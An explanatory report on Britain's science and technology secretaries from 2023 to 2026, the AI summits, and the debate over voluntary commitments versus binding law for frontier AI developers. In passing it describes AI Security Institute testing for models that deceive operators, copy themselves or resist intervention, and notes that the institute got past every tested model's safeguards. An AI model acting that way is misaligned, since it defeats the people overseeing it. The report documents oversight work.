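# UK Science, Innovation and Technology Secretaries and the AI Summits, 2023 to 2026

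## The office, the summits and the question of regulation

The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology was the British cabinet minister responsible for science, research, digital policy and artificial intelligence from 7 February 2023 to 20 July 2026. The minister ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led the government's AI policy and included the public body that tests advanced AI models. Three politicians held the post, and a fourth covered a maternity leave. The three differed on whether the law should bind developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build such models. Michelle Donelan wanted voluntary promises before any law, Peter Kyle promised a law, and Liz Kendall preferred to regulate AI where people use it. Over the same years, governments held four international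 AI summits, the first convened by Britain.

### A department for new technologies

A Secretary of State is a cabinet minister who usually heads a department. The monarch appoints them on the Prime Minister's advice, and the Prime Minister can dismiss them at any time. Within the department's remit, the minister sets policy, spends the budget, negotiates with companies and represents Britain abroad. The minister cannot place a new legal duty on a company without an Act of Parliament or rules made under one. To introduce a bill, the minister must first win the support of cabinet colleagues and a place in the government's legislative programme. A technology secretary could therefore ask an AI company to test its models, but could not compel it to do so without legislation.

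Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister, created DSIT in a reshuffle on 7 February 2023, combining science and research from the old business department with digital policy from the culture department. Responsibility for AI also came from the culture department, which had housed the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small policy unit. The UK government's founding paper, *Making government deliver for the British people*, set out DSIT's tasks, which included funding research, spreading innovation in the health service and schools, getting the Online Safety Bill through Parliament, and delivering "regulatory reforms to drive competition and promote innovation". A government press release that week, *Science, innovation and technology takes top seat at cabinet table*, listed five "technologies of tomorrow" that one department would hold for the first time: AI, quantum technology, engineering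 biology, semiconductors and future telecoms.

DSIT therefore took on AI as a source of growth. ChatGPT had been public for about ten weeks, and neither document treats AI chiefly as a danger. The department's stated purpose did include safety. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* quotes it as saying that DSIT would speed up innovation and investment, and also ensure that technologies "are safely developed and deployed across the UK". The same minister courted AI companies for investment and decided how hard to press them on safety. This is fairly common in government, but it meant that a single office had to deal with the argument over regulation.

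There was also an administrative case for keeping AI in DSIT. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Heloise Dunlop calls AI an "expansive and ill-defined policy area". In her view, DSIT could consider it alongside other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's own digital strategy. DSIT took on digital strategy only in 2024. After winning that year's election, Labour moved two units there from the Cabinet Office: the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's online services, and an in-house team that builds AI tools for the public sector. DSIT had nearly 3,000 staff in 2024/25, the financial year of the move.

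Donelan, who had run the culture department, was the first to hold the post. Chloe Smith, a fellow Conservative, covered her maternity leave from 28 April to 20 July 2023. Donelan then returned and stayed until the Conservatives lost the general election on 4 July 2024. Kyle took over for Labour the next day and left on 5 September 2025, when Keir Starmer reshuffled his cabinet. Kendall replaced him that day and was the last to hold the post. On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister and abolished both the post and the department.

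### Where the functions went

Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, set out the details the next day in a written statement to Parliament titled "Machinery of Government Changes", the civil service's phrase for moving work between departments. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reports that the changes took practical effect on 21 July "where possible".

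The UK government's subsequent fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, describes how DSIT's work was split among three departments. Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, which regained the word "digital" in its name. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government on the Prime Minister's behalf, took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to drive overall strategy.

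The fact sheet does not cover who regulates AI. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, a trade-press report, lists AI regulation under the enlarged business department, while AI strategy sits in the Cabinet Office and the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds a joint post in the two. According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), the government told a parliamentary committee on 10 September that it had not yet settled where a small number of policy areas and corporate functions would go, and that it hoped to finish by the end of the month.

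Claire Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, written for BCS, the professional body for computing, quotes Baroness Smith's reason for dividing the work among three departments. The minister argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of industry, culture and public services, so their functions belong wherever they can have the most direct effect. The same reasoning would apply to energy, which also underlies every industry, yet Sunak gave energy its own department in the reshuffle that produced DSIT. Her argument is also about growth and public services, and it leaves open whether AI companies are easier to oversee from three departments than from one.

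Dunlop concedes that DSIT at first "struggled to exercise clout across government", and that after taking on digital government it had trouble filling senior posts and coping with the amount of reorganisation. Her concession carries some weight because the article in which she makes it calls the abolition a mistake. She would have given the department the backing it lacked. She notes that reorganisations of this kind can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and that this one began just as DSIT had recovered from its own creation. The lack of clout is the most serious weakness for AI policy, because a department can run a testing programme from its own budget but needs the support of the rest of the cabinet to get a bill.

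### The four summits

The AI summits are meetings of governments that companies, researchers and campaign groups also attend. No treaty established the series and it has no permanent staff, so each host chooses the title, the themes and the guest list. Nothing that governments or companies sign there is legally binding. The first summit took place at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War.

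| Date | Place and host | Official title and theme | Who led for the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit: the risks of frontier AI | Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister, with Michelle Donelan |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea, with the UK as co-host | AI Seoul Summit: safety, innovation and inclusivity | Rishi Sunak, by video link, with Michelle Donelan |
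| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit: public interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Peter Kyle |
| Week of 16 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | AI Impact Summit: people, planet and progress | David Lammy, Deputy Prime Minister |

Switzerland is to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

Safety was the whole agenda at Bletchley, one of three themes in Seoul, and part of one of five themes in Paris. Britain's role also shrank, from host to co-host to guest. Both changes mattered to the technology secretaries because a summit was the only occasion on which a British minister could seek the same promise from American, European and Asian companies at once, without a vote in Parliament.

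### What the AI Security Institute does

AI companies' safety promises are more credible if somebody outside the company can check them, and in Britain that is the job of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Donelan's department set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Kyle renamed it in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside government, staffed largely by technical specialists.

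AISI's central work is evaluating AI models. Developers give it access to a model, sometimes before public release. Researchers then measure capabilities that might cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or giving a novice practical help with dangerous biology. They also attack the model's safeguards to see how much effort it takes to get past its refusals. AISI passes its findings to the developer, which can fix faults before release. It also informs ministers and publishes some of the results.

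AISI's testing depends on developers' agreement. No Act of Parliament established AISI, and it had no statutory powers throughout DSIT's existence. It could not compel a company to hand over a model, allow more time for testing, fix a problem or stop a release. The quality of a test therefore depends partly on which version of the model the developer agrees to share, how many days it allows, and whether it lets AISI staff examine the model with the safeguards off. The transfer to the Cabinet Office brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister but did not in itself give it any new legal powers.

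### Three answers to one question

Ministers had three main ways to deal with the companies. *Voluntary commitments* are public promises on testing and safety that are not legally enforceable. *Binding regulation* puts legal duties on AI developers, with penalties for breach. *Regulation at the point of use* leaves AI to each sector's existing regulator and places no duties on the developer of the underlying model.

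Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions after surgery. It buys the chatbot from a small software firm, which pays a large AI company for access to the underlying model. The chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and the patient falls gravely ill.

The hospital, and possibly the software firm, will have to answer for this whichever policy the government picks. The hospital owes its patients a duty of care, and the patient can sue for negligence. The Care Quality Commission also inspects hospitals in England. If the chatbot counts as a medical device, the software firm has to satisfy the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The three policies differ in how they treat the company that made the model.

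Under voluntary commitments, an AI company promises to test its models for severe risks before release and perhaps to let AISI examine them. If it skips the tests, ministers can complain, newspapers can report it and the company may lose customers, but it has broken no law and pays no fine. The approach is attractive because a minister can agree a promise in weeks and revise it when the technology changes. Its weakness is that the promise matters most when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage, for example when a rival is about to release a stronger model and a delay for testing would let the rival take the lead.

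Binding regulation would make the promise a legal duty. A regulator could fine the company for skipping the tests even if no patient came to harm, and competitors would face the same rule. But Parliament would have to decide in advance which models the law covers and what counts as an adequate test, and both decisions would go out of date quickly. Most frontier developers are also American or Chinese, and a company that dislikes British rules can release its model late in Britain, or not at all. How likely a company is to do that depends on how much it wants British customers, which nobody can work out by reasoning alone.

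If the government regulates AI only at the point of use, an inquiry into a hospital chatbot covers just the hospital and the software firm that supplied it. The medical regulator asks whether the firm showed that the chatbot was safe for patients, and the hospital inspector asks whether staff supervised it properly. Both know far more about medicine than any AI regulator would, and a school or a bank that uses the same model faces rules suited to its own sector. The model's developer answers to neither the medical regulator nor the hospital inspector unless it sells the medical product itself. But the software firm may be unable to find a fault deep in a model it rents, and if the same fault also appears in a bank and a school, three regulators each see a single odd incident.

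Somebody with no connection to medicine could also use the same model to break into the hospital's computers and shut down the wards. The police could pursue the attacker afterwards, and the hospital might have to explain its weak defences, but no sector regulator would have approved this use or been able to refuse it. Regulation at the point of use helps least in this case, and duties on the developer, whether voluntary or legal, help most. Nearly the reverse is true of the painkiller case, because a law on frontier models would probably focus on catastrophic risks, and a developer could comply with it fully while its model still got a dose wrong. Part of the British dispute arises because people thinking of the hospital's patient and people thinking of the attacker can each find the other side's policy irrelevant.

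A government can regulate both the developers of AI models and the use of AI in particular sectors. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models and separate duties on those who supply or use AI in sensitive settings such as medicine. In Britain, sector regulators were already overseeing the use of AI throughout DSIT's existence, and each secretary faced the question of what rules, if any, to add for developers.

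## Michelle Donelan's case for voluntary commitments before law

Donelan chose not to add legal duties for the time being, but she never argued that developers should be permanently exempt from them. In November 2023 Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, pressed her to act before the coming election. She told him that "we will eventually have to legislate", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), the official record of the debate. Her disagreement with Labour was about when to legislate, which depended largely on how much the government still had to learn.

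### The white paper of March 2023

Seven weeks after DSIT opened, Donelan published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper setting out the UK government's policy for consultation. It proposed regulating AI at the point of use. Her foreword justifies this with the example of a chatbot, which carries very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice.

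Existing regulators were to apply five principles, each in its own sector:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust
- they should be as transparent and explainable as the setting calls for
- they should treat people fairly
- somebody should oversee them and answer for what they do
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and get a remedy

The principles had no legal force. The government ruled out a new AI regulator and kept a few central functions for itself, such as monitoring risks across the economy and looking for gaps between regulators. It expected to later require regulators by law to have "due regard" to the principles, but would drop the idea if regulators managed without it. Even this duty would not have applied to AI companies. Clark pointed out in November that the duty was missing from the King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws.

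At this stage Donelan's reasons were mainly economic. She wrote that legislating too early would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses", and she hoped that a light approach would attract AI companies from overseas. She listed physical harm, damage to national security and risks to mental health as dangers, but her foreword does not mention humans losing control of AI.

### Why she wanted to wait

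By the autumn Donelan was describing graver dangers. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, she said that frontier AI posed potentially "catastrophic risks", as well as risks of misuse and loss of control. She added that the government did not know whether, how or when some of these threats would materialise. That evening, in *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*, she said that ministers could not dismiss the "countless experts" who warned of "humans losing control". In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, she said that safety could not be left "to private actors alone".

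Matt Rodda, who spoke for Labour in the Commons debate, said it was confusing to hear the Prime Minister warn of dangers to the British way of life and then say he was in no rush to regulate.

Donelan thought an early law would commit Parliament to long-term solutions for problems that nobody yet understood. She called the likely result a "snapshot in time". She also told MPs that a bill would take about a year, while the next set of models would arrive within six months. She believed broad rules would do economic damage. At Guildhall she contrasted the 0.1% of the sector working at the frontier with the other 99.9%, and warned that a single system for both would fail. In her view, voluntary commitments could start immediately, while the government built a team able to test models and find out which of the feared dangers were real.

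Donelan's point about ignorance is her strongest. At the time, companies did most testing of advanced models in-house, so officials drafting a legal duty to test would have had little experience of what a good test looked like. Her point about speed is much weaker. If a bill takes a year and new models come every six months, delaying the bill leaves the law further behind. The contrast between the 0.1% and the 99.9% is not an argument against Labour's proposal, because Rodda wanted binding rules only for companies developing the most powerful models.

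Rodda also asked what would happen if a new company with advanced capabilities declined to join the voluntary scheme, or if a member stopped cooperating. Donelan replied that Britain already had multiple regulators and that the companies' agreement to testing was "monumental". She did not name a mechanism for dealing with either case.

### From taskforce to institute

The team that would do the testing began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a group inside DSIT chaired by the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. On 26 October 2023, Sunak announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would replace it. Donelan (2023) explained the change to a Lords committee in a letter dated 2 November, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. A week later, she told the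 Commons that she had confirmed the institute's funding for the rest of the decade.

In her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Donelan defined the new body's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The paper argues that the state should do this work because outsiders could not verify the results of the companies' own tests, and because some tests, especially those touching on national security, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. One of the four areas for early testing was loss of control, which covered whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when humans tried to intervene.

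The institute would not certify any model as safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". This fits Donelan's view that the government should understand AI before taking powers to regulate it.

### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

Donelan's approach needed other countries because few frontier developers are British. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged that control problems could arise if a model doesn't behave as humans intend. They were vaguer about action, agreeing to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which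 could differ by country.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Some MPs had objected to China's invitation, and Donelan told the Commons that no serious discussion of AI could leave out the country that ranked second in the world. Getting the United States and China to endorse the same warning was a diplomatic success, though the text was easy to endorse because it required so little.

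The talks on testing involved a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the second day, lists ten countries and the EU, but not China. It also lists ten company participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

Donelan described the outcome to MPs as an agreement on "Government-led testing pre-deployment" and "truly a game changer". The summit statement was more modest. Those present agreed that tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after" release, and governments accepted a growing role in ensuring this for models "developed within their countries", which for Britain covers very few frontier models. No company committed in that statement to hand over a particular model by a particular date. A ministerial statement dated 9 November on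 the UK Parliament website describes a somewhat firmer commitment by companies at the summit to work with the institute so that it could test their frontier models before deployment. Companies and ministers could still disagree about how much access this meant.

### The concession of February 2024

Donelan moved some way towards her critics in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's reply to the consultation on its white paper of the same name. Ministers now accepted that regulating AI by its use could miss important risks from the most capable general-purpose models. These models do not fit within any one regulator's remit, and their developers "face the least clear legal responsibilities".

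The paper illustrates the problem with an imaginary accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The tool rejects a well-suited applicant because of bias in an underlying model that a foreign company trained on skewed employment records. The accountants would generally be liable under equality law, although they had no part in building the model and are poorly placed to find the bias.

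The government also admitted that competition might push companies away from the public good, and that voluntary promises would become harder to manage if more firms reached the frontier. It expected every country to want mandatory rules for these developers eventually. The rules it outlined would cover only a few companies, using thresholds that officials could change as the technology advanced. Initial thresholds might combine the computing power used in training with tests of risky capabilities. Adjustable thresholds partly answer Donelan's objection about laws going out of date, because Parliament could write the duty into statute and let a regulator change the threshold.

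Before legislating, however, the government would have to conclude that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- it had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- a law would reduce them significantly "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

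The government required all of these conditions to be met, and it would judge each one itself. It gave no figures and no date for a decision. A single unreliable company might be enough to satisfy the condition on voluntary measures, but nobody can show in advance that a law will leave innovation unharmed. A minister who did not want a bill could therefore wait almost indefinitely without departing from the policy. Still, the policy had changed substantially since the white paper of March 2023, when the only new duty under consideration was one on regulators. Eleven months later, Donelan's department was making a case for duties on developers.

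### The American agreement and the Seoul commitments

On 1 April 2024 Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as setting up a partnership between the two countries' AI safety institutes. The Bletchley participants had agreed that each government would oversee the testing of models made in its own country, so the British institute had good reason to work closely with its American counterpart. But the memorandum was a statement of intent between governments, and could not make American companies cooperate with either institute.

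The Seoul summit in May produced the most detailed promises of Donelan's time in office. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

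Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks by the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text's eight numbered clauses in full. Clauses I to IV contain most of the substance and are easiest to follow through an invented example.

Suppose a company is training a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under clause I, the company assesses that risk, including before release, and considers outside test results "as appropriate". Clause II requires it to say in advance how much help would be intolerable, and to check whether the model has reached that point. Under clause III, it explains which safeguards would bring the risk back down, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or protecting it from theft.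 If the safeguards are not good enough, clause IV requires the company to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Donelan summed up the companies' commitment in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* as "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and decides whether a model has crossed them. The remaining clauses open this process to outsiders only slightly. Clause V commits companies to keep improving their methods, and clause VI to assign staff and resources to the work. Clause VII promises public transparency, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. Under clause VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their work. Companies may change their approach later if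 they publish their reasons.

Bengio, whom the government quoted in its announcement, welcomed the promises but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Donelan was still holding off on legislation. She told a reporter in Seoul that a law "can't be out of date by the time you actually publish it" (Landi, 2024, *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*). She thought the summits were helping ministers learn what to put in a law.

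Governments also made promises. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' declaration, which lists the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley. The next day, a wider group of 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement. They agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, with proposals ready to discuss before Paris. Their examples of such risks were AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. China took part in person but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had also backed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign either. Mexico and New Zealand signed, although they had not backed the Bletchley Declaration.

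### Did the companies keep their promises?

Four major developers had promised at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some of the delay may have been because the institute was less than six months old. When Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problems with access, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

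Donelan left office that July, so the Paris deadline fell under Kyle, whose party planned to make the commitments binding. Several of the biggest developers met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed at Seoul, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. xAI produced only a draft in time.

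METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the central promise in the better frameworks, which set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards fall short. But the companies expressed only "intentions to explore" outside supervision, such as oversight by third parties or boards.

A dispute in 2025 showed how loose the wording was. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March and published a safety report some weeks later. In August a cross-party group of British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model. The parliamentarians had a fair complaint about the spirit of the agreement, since a safety report is most useful before the public gets the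 model, but it is less clear whether Google broke the agreement's terms. Clause I requires a company to assess risks before release, while clause VII, on transparency, sets no deadline for disclosing the results.

The frameworks have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks, and the median was about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every point would have reached 54%, so the immaturity of the science does not fully explain the low scores. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a firm with a thin document may still test carefully. But the assessment also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Donelan's department had made a law depend partly on whether ministers could be confident that all the relevant companies were keeping their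 promises, and ministers would have struggled to establish that with frameworks this vague.

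## Peter Kyle's promise of a binding law and the turn to security

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election, quoted in Computer Weekly, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle had developed the policy in opposition. In November 2023 he said that companies would have to tell the government before training models above a certain capability level, test them under independent oversight and keep them secure. In February 2024 he added that they would have to share test results with the government.

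### The bill Kyle described

By the autumn of 2024 the plan had shrunk to two measures, which Kyle described at a Financial Times conference that November, according to Tech Monitor. A bill would make the voluntary agreements on testing legally binding for leading developers and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. He expected to legislate in 2025. Computing reports that he also assured technology firms this would not be a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which everybody adds a measure of their own.

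Kyle gave MPs a fuller explanation on 3 December, recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). He said he was "not changing the voluntary code itself", only giving it legal force. He argued that frontier AI had become so powerful that he did not think anyone could go on television and justify leaving it to a code among the companies. He wanted Parliament to set AISI's long-term objectives in law so that no minister, "including me", could play games with it.

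Kyle kept the bill narrow because AI is a general-purpose technology. It would soon reach every office, as well as hospital scanners and the electricity grid, and he thought a law naming every possible use would lead to over-regulation. AISI would deal with frontier models before release, and existing regulators would deal with AI once people were using it. He had asked each regulator to assess how AI would affect its sector, and offered money to those without the skills to do so. He also wanted models built in America and Britain "to get there first", which helps to explain why he took care to reassure developers.

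Allison Gardner, a Labour member of the committee, worried that problems could fall between regulators, for example when a medical device passed from the body that approves it to the one that inspects hospitals. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, suggested that Kyle reply in writing.

It was also unclear what the bill would make binding. Kyle spoke of a single voluntary code, but companies had backed government testing at Bletchley and promised safety frameworks of their own in Seoul. Requiring companies to let AISI test their models would have removed the institute's main weakness. But if the bill had only required companies to follow their own frameworks, a company with strict, precise thresholds would have faced more legal risk than a rival with vague ones, which would have given companies a reason to weaken their frameworks.

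*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the think tank founded by the former Labour Prime Minister, had warned of part of this problem. It called the Seoul promises a good starting point, but said that not all of them would translate easily into legal duties and advised against copying them into an Act. It recommended that Parliament set principles and leave thresholds and test methods to expert bodies.

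The paper supported independence for AISI and cited as a warning the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent but never did. But it argued against making AISI a regulator, because companies trusted AISI as a technical body. Somebody else would then have to punish companies that broke the law, and Kyle did not name an enforcer or a penalty in his answers to the committee on the bill.

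Kyle's reliance on existing regulators also looks optimistic given the paper's figures. The government had allocated £10 million to improve regulators' AI capabilities, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. Some uses of AI, such as educational technology, had no regulator at all. The paper accepted that a narrow bill could come first, provided ministers published a plan for the remaining gaps alongside it.

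### Fourteen months without a consultation

The first sign of delay came within two weeks of the election, when the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the pledge but the accompanying list of bills included none on AI, as the law firm Linklaters' *UK’s new government makes moves on AI safety* notes. On 26 July Kyle promised that the government would "shortly launch a consultation" on its proposals. In January 2025, in its response to the Commons science committee, the government agreed that a law was necessary and said it would publish the consultation shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

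In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had first hoped to publish the bill before Christmas but no longer expected it before the summer. Its Labour sources attributed the delay to Donald Trump's return to the White House. Ministers wanted to align with his administration and feared that new rules would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

In June the newspaper reported that the bill had been delayed by at least another year. Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" bill for the next parliamentary session, covering copyright as well as safety. This was much closer to the broad bill he had promised to avoid. The copyright dispute is about whether developers may train models on books, music and journalism without permission. A short bill based on promises the companies had already made would now have to wait for AI developers and the creative industries to settle that dispute,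 and they were far from agreement.

The government itself said it was still working on the proposals. In a letter to a Conservative peer that July, the culture minister Twycross (2025) wrote that ministers still intended to legislate, but that a law "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". This explanation is closer to the reported one than it looks, because waiting for a global approach would in practice mean waiting for the United States. Such an approach would mean little without American participation, and the Trump administration was hostile to new regulation.

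Onwurah, a Labour MP herself, criticised the delay, as did the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further* (2025), published days after Kyle left the department. Olney had asked in Parliament when the consultation would appear and received a general statement about regulators without a date. She wanted AISI to have regulatory powers, which the Blair Institute's paper had opposed.

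City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* quotes Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, as saying that "every delay puts us all at risk". It also cites a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator. Supporting a regulator is easy when a poll doesn't mention costs, but the result suggests that voters were not holding Kyle back. He left office on 5 September 2025 with the consultation unpublished, and his successor dropped the bill.

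### The refusal in Paris

Kyle led for Britain at the Paris summit in February 2025, in the same month as the first reports of the bill's delay. The summit's declaration, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
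- innovation without excessive market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- international cooperation on governance

Fifty-eight countries signed, including France, India and China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States did not sign.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". That is a fair description. The declaration praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there, but it never mentions national security, biological weapons or loss of control. It also omits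 the shared thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had promised to work on before Paris.

It is less obvious why the text's lack of substance was a reason not to sign. The Bletchley Declaration had also committed its signatories to little, though it described the dangers far more bluntly. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that Britain risked undercutting its credibility as a leader on safe AI.

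When Onwurah asked Kyle the next day to explain the decision, he said that national security, an issue Britain had "wanted to raise at the summit", had prevented the government from signing. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025) also records his list of what Britain did sign in Paris, including agreements on sustainable AI, cybersecurity and AI's effects on work. He did not say what wording would have satisfied him.

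Many suspected American influence. JD Vance, the US Vice President, had told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The Law Gazette largely accepted the denial and concluded that the two countries had refused for apparently contrary reasons, Britain because it found the text too weak and the United States because it disliked regulation in general. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the refusal might be a signal to markets and trade partners rather than a major change of policy.

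UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, supported the decision, but not for the reasons the government gave. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the chance to keep working closely with American partners and worried about balancing environmental duties with the industry's need for energy. Few of those who heard the news seem to have understood the decision as a complaint that the declaration said too little about danger.

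### From safety to security

Three days after the summit ended, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do.

The announcement gave AISI some new work. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. This came weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with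 a cheap and capable open model.

The announcement also said that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in a statement to both Houses, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of DSIT dealt with bias. In a letter to Onwurah the same day, Kyle (2025) gave as examples a challenge programme that supported ways of reducing discrimination and the department's work on AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy).

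Birtwistle was not persuaded. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) quotes him as "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's scope, after earlier promising, he said, to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute. A small programme elsewhere in DSIT is a poor substitute in one respect, because AISI's access to the underlying models made it well placed to look for faults like the one in the hypothetical recruitment tool that Donelan's department had described. Kyle had now told AISI to concentrate on other things.

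Loss of control stayed within the institute's remit. The press release does not list it as an example, but Kyle told the Munich audience that AISI's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He said that losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental tasks, "would be catastrophic" and that the world must avoid it "at all costs".

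Kyle said that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months and that it was "almost certain" they would keep improving, though he did not say when AGI might arrive. In 2024 models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every model it tested. He also saw "glimmers" of AI agents that could act on their own. These developments were a reason to move quickly on his bill, which was still unpublished.

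Kyle promised that AISI's work would not change, and later evidence supports him on loss of control. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broader than crime and national security. In a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer quoted the renamed institute's warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

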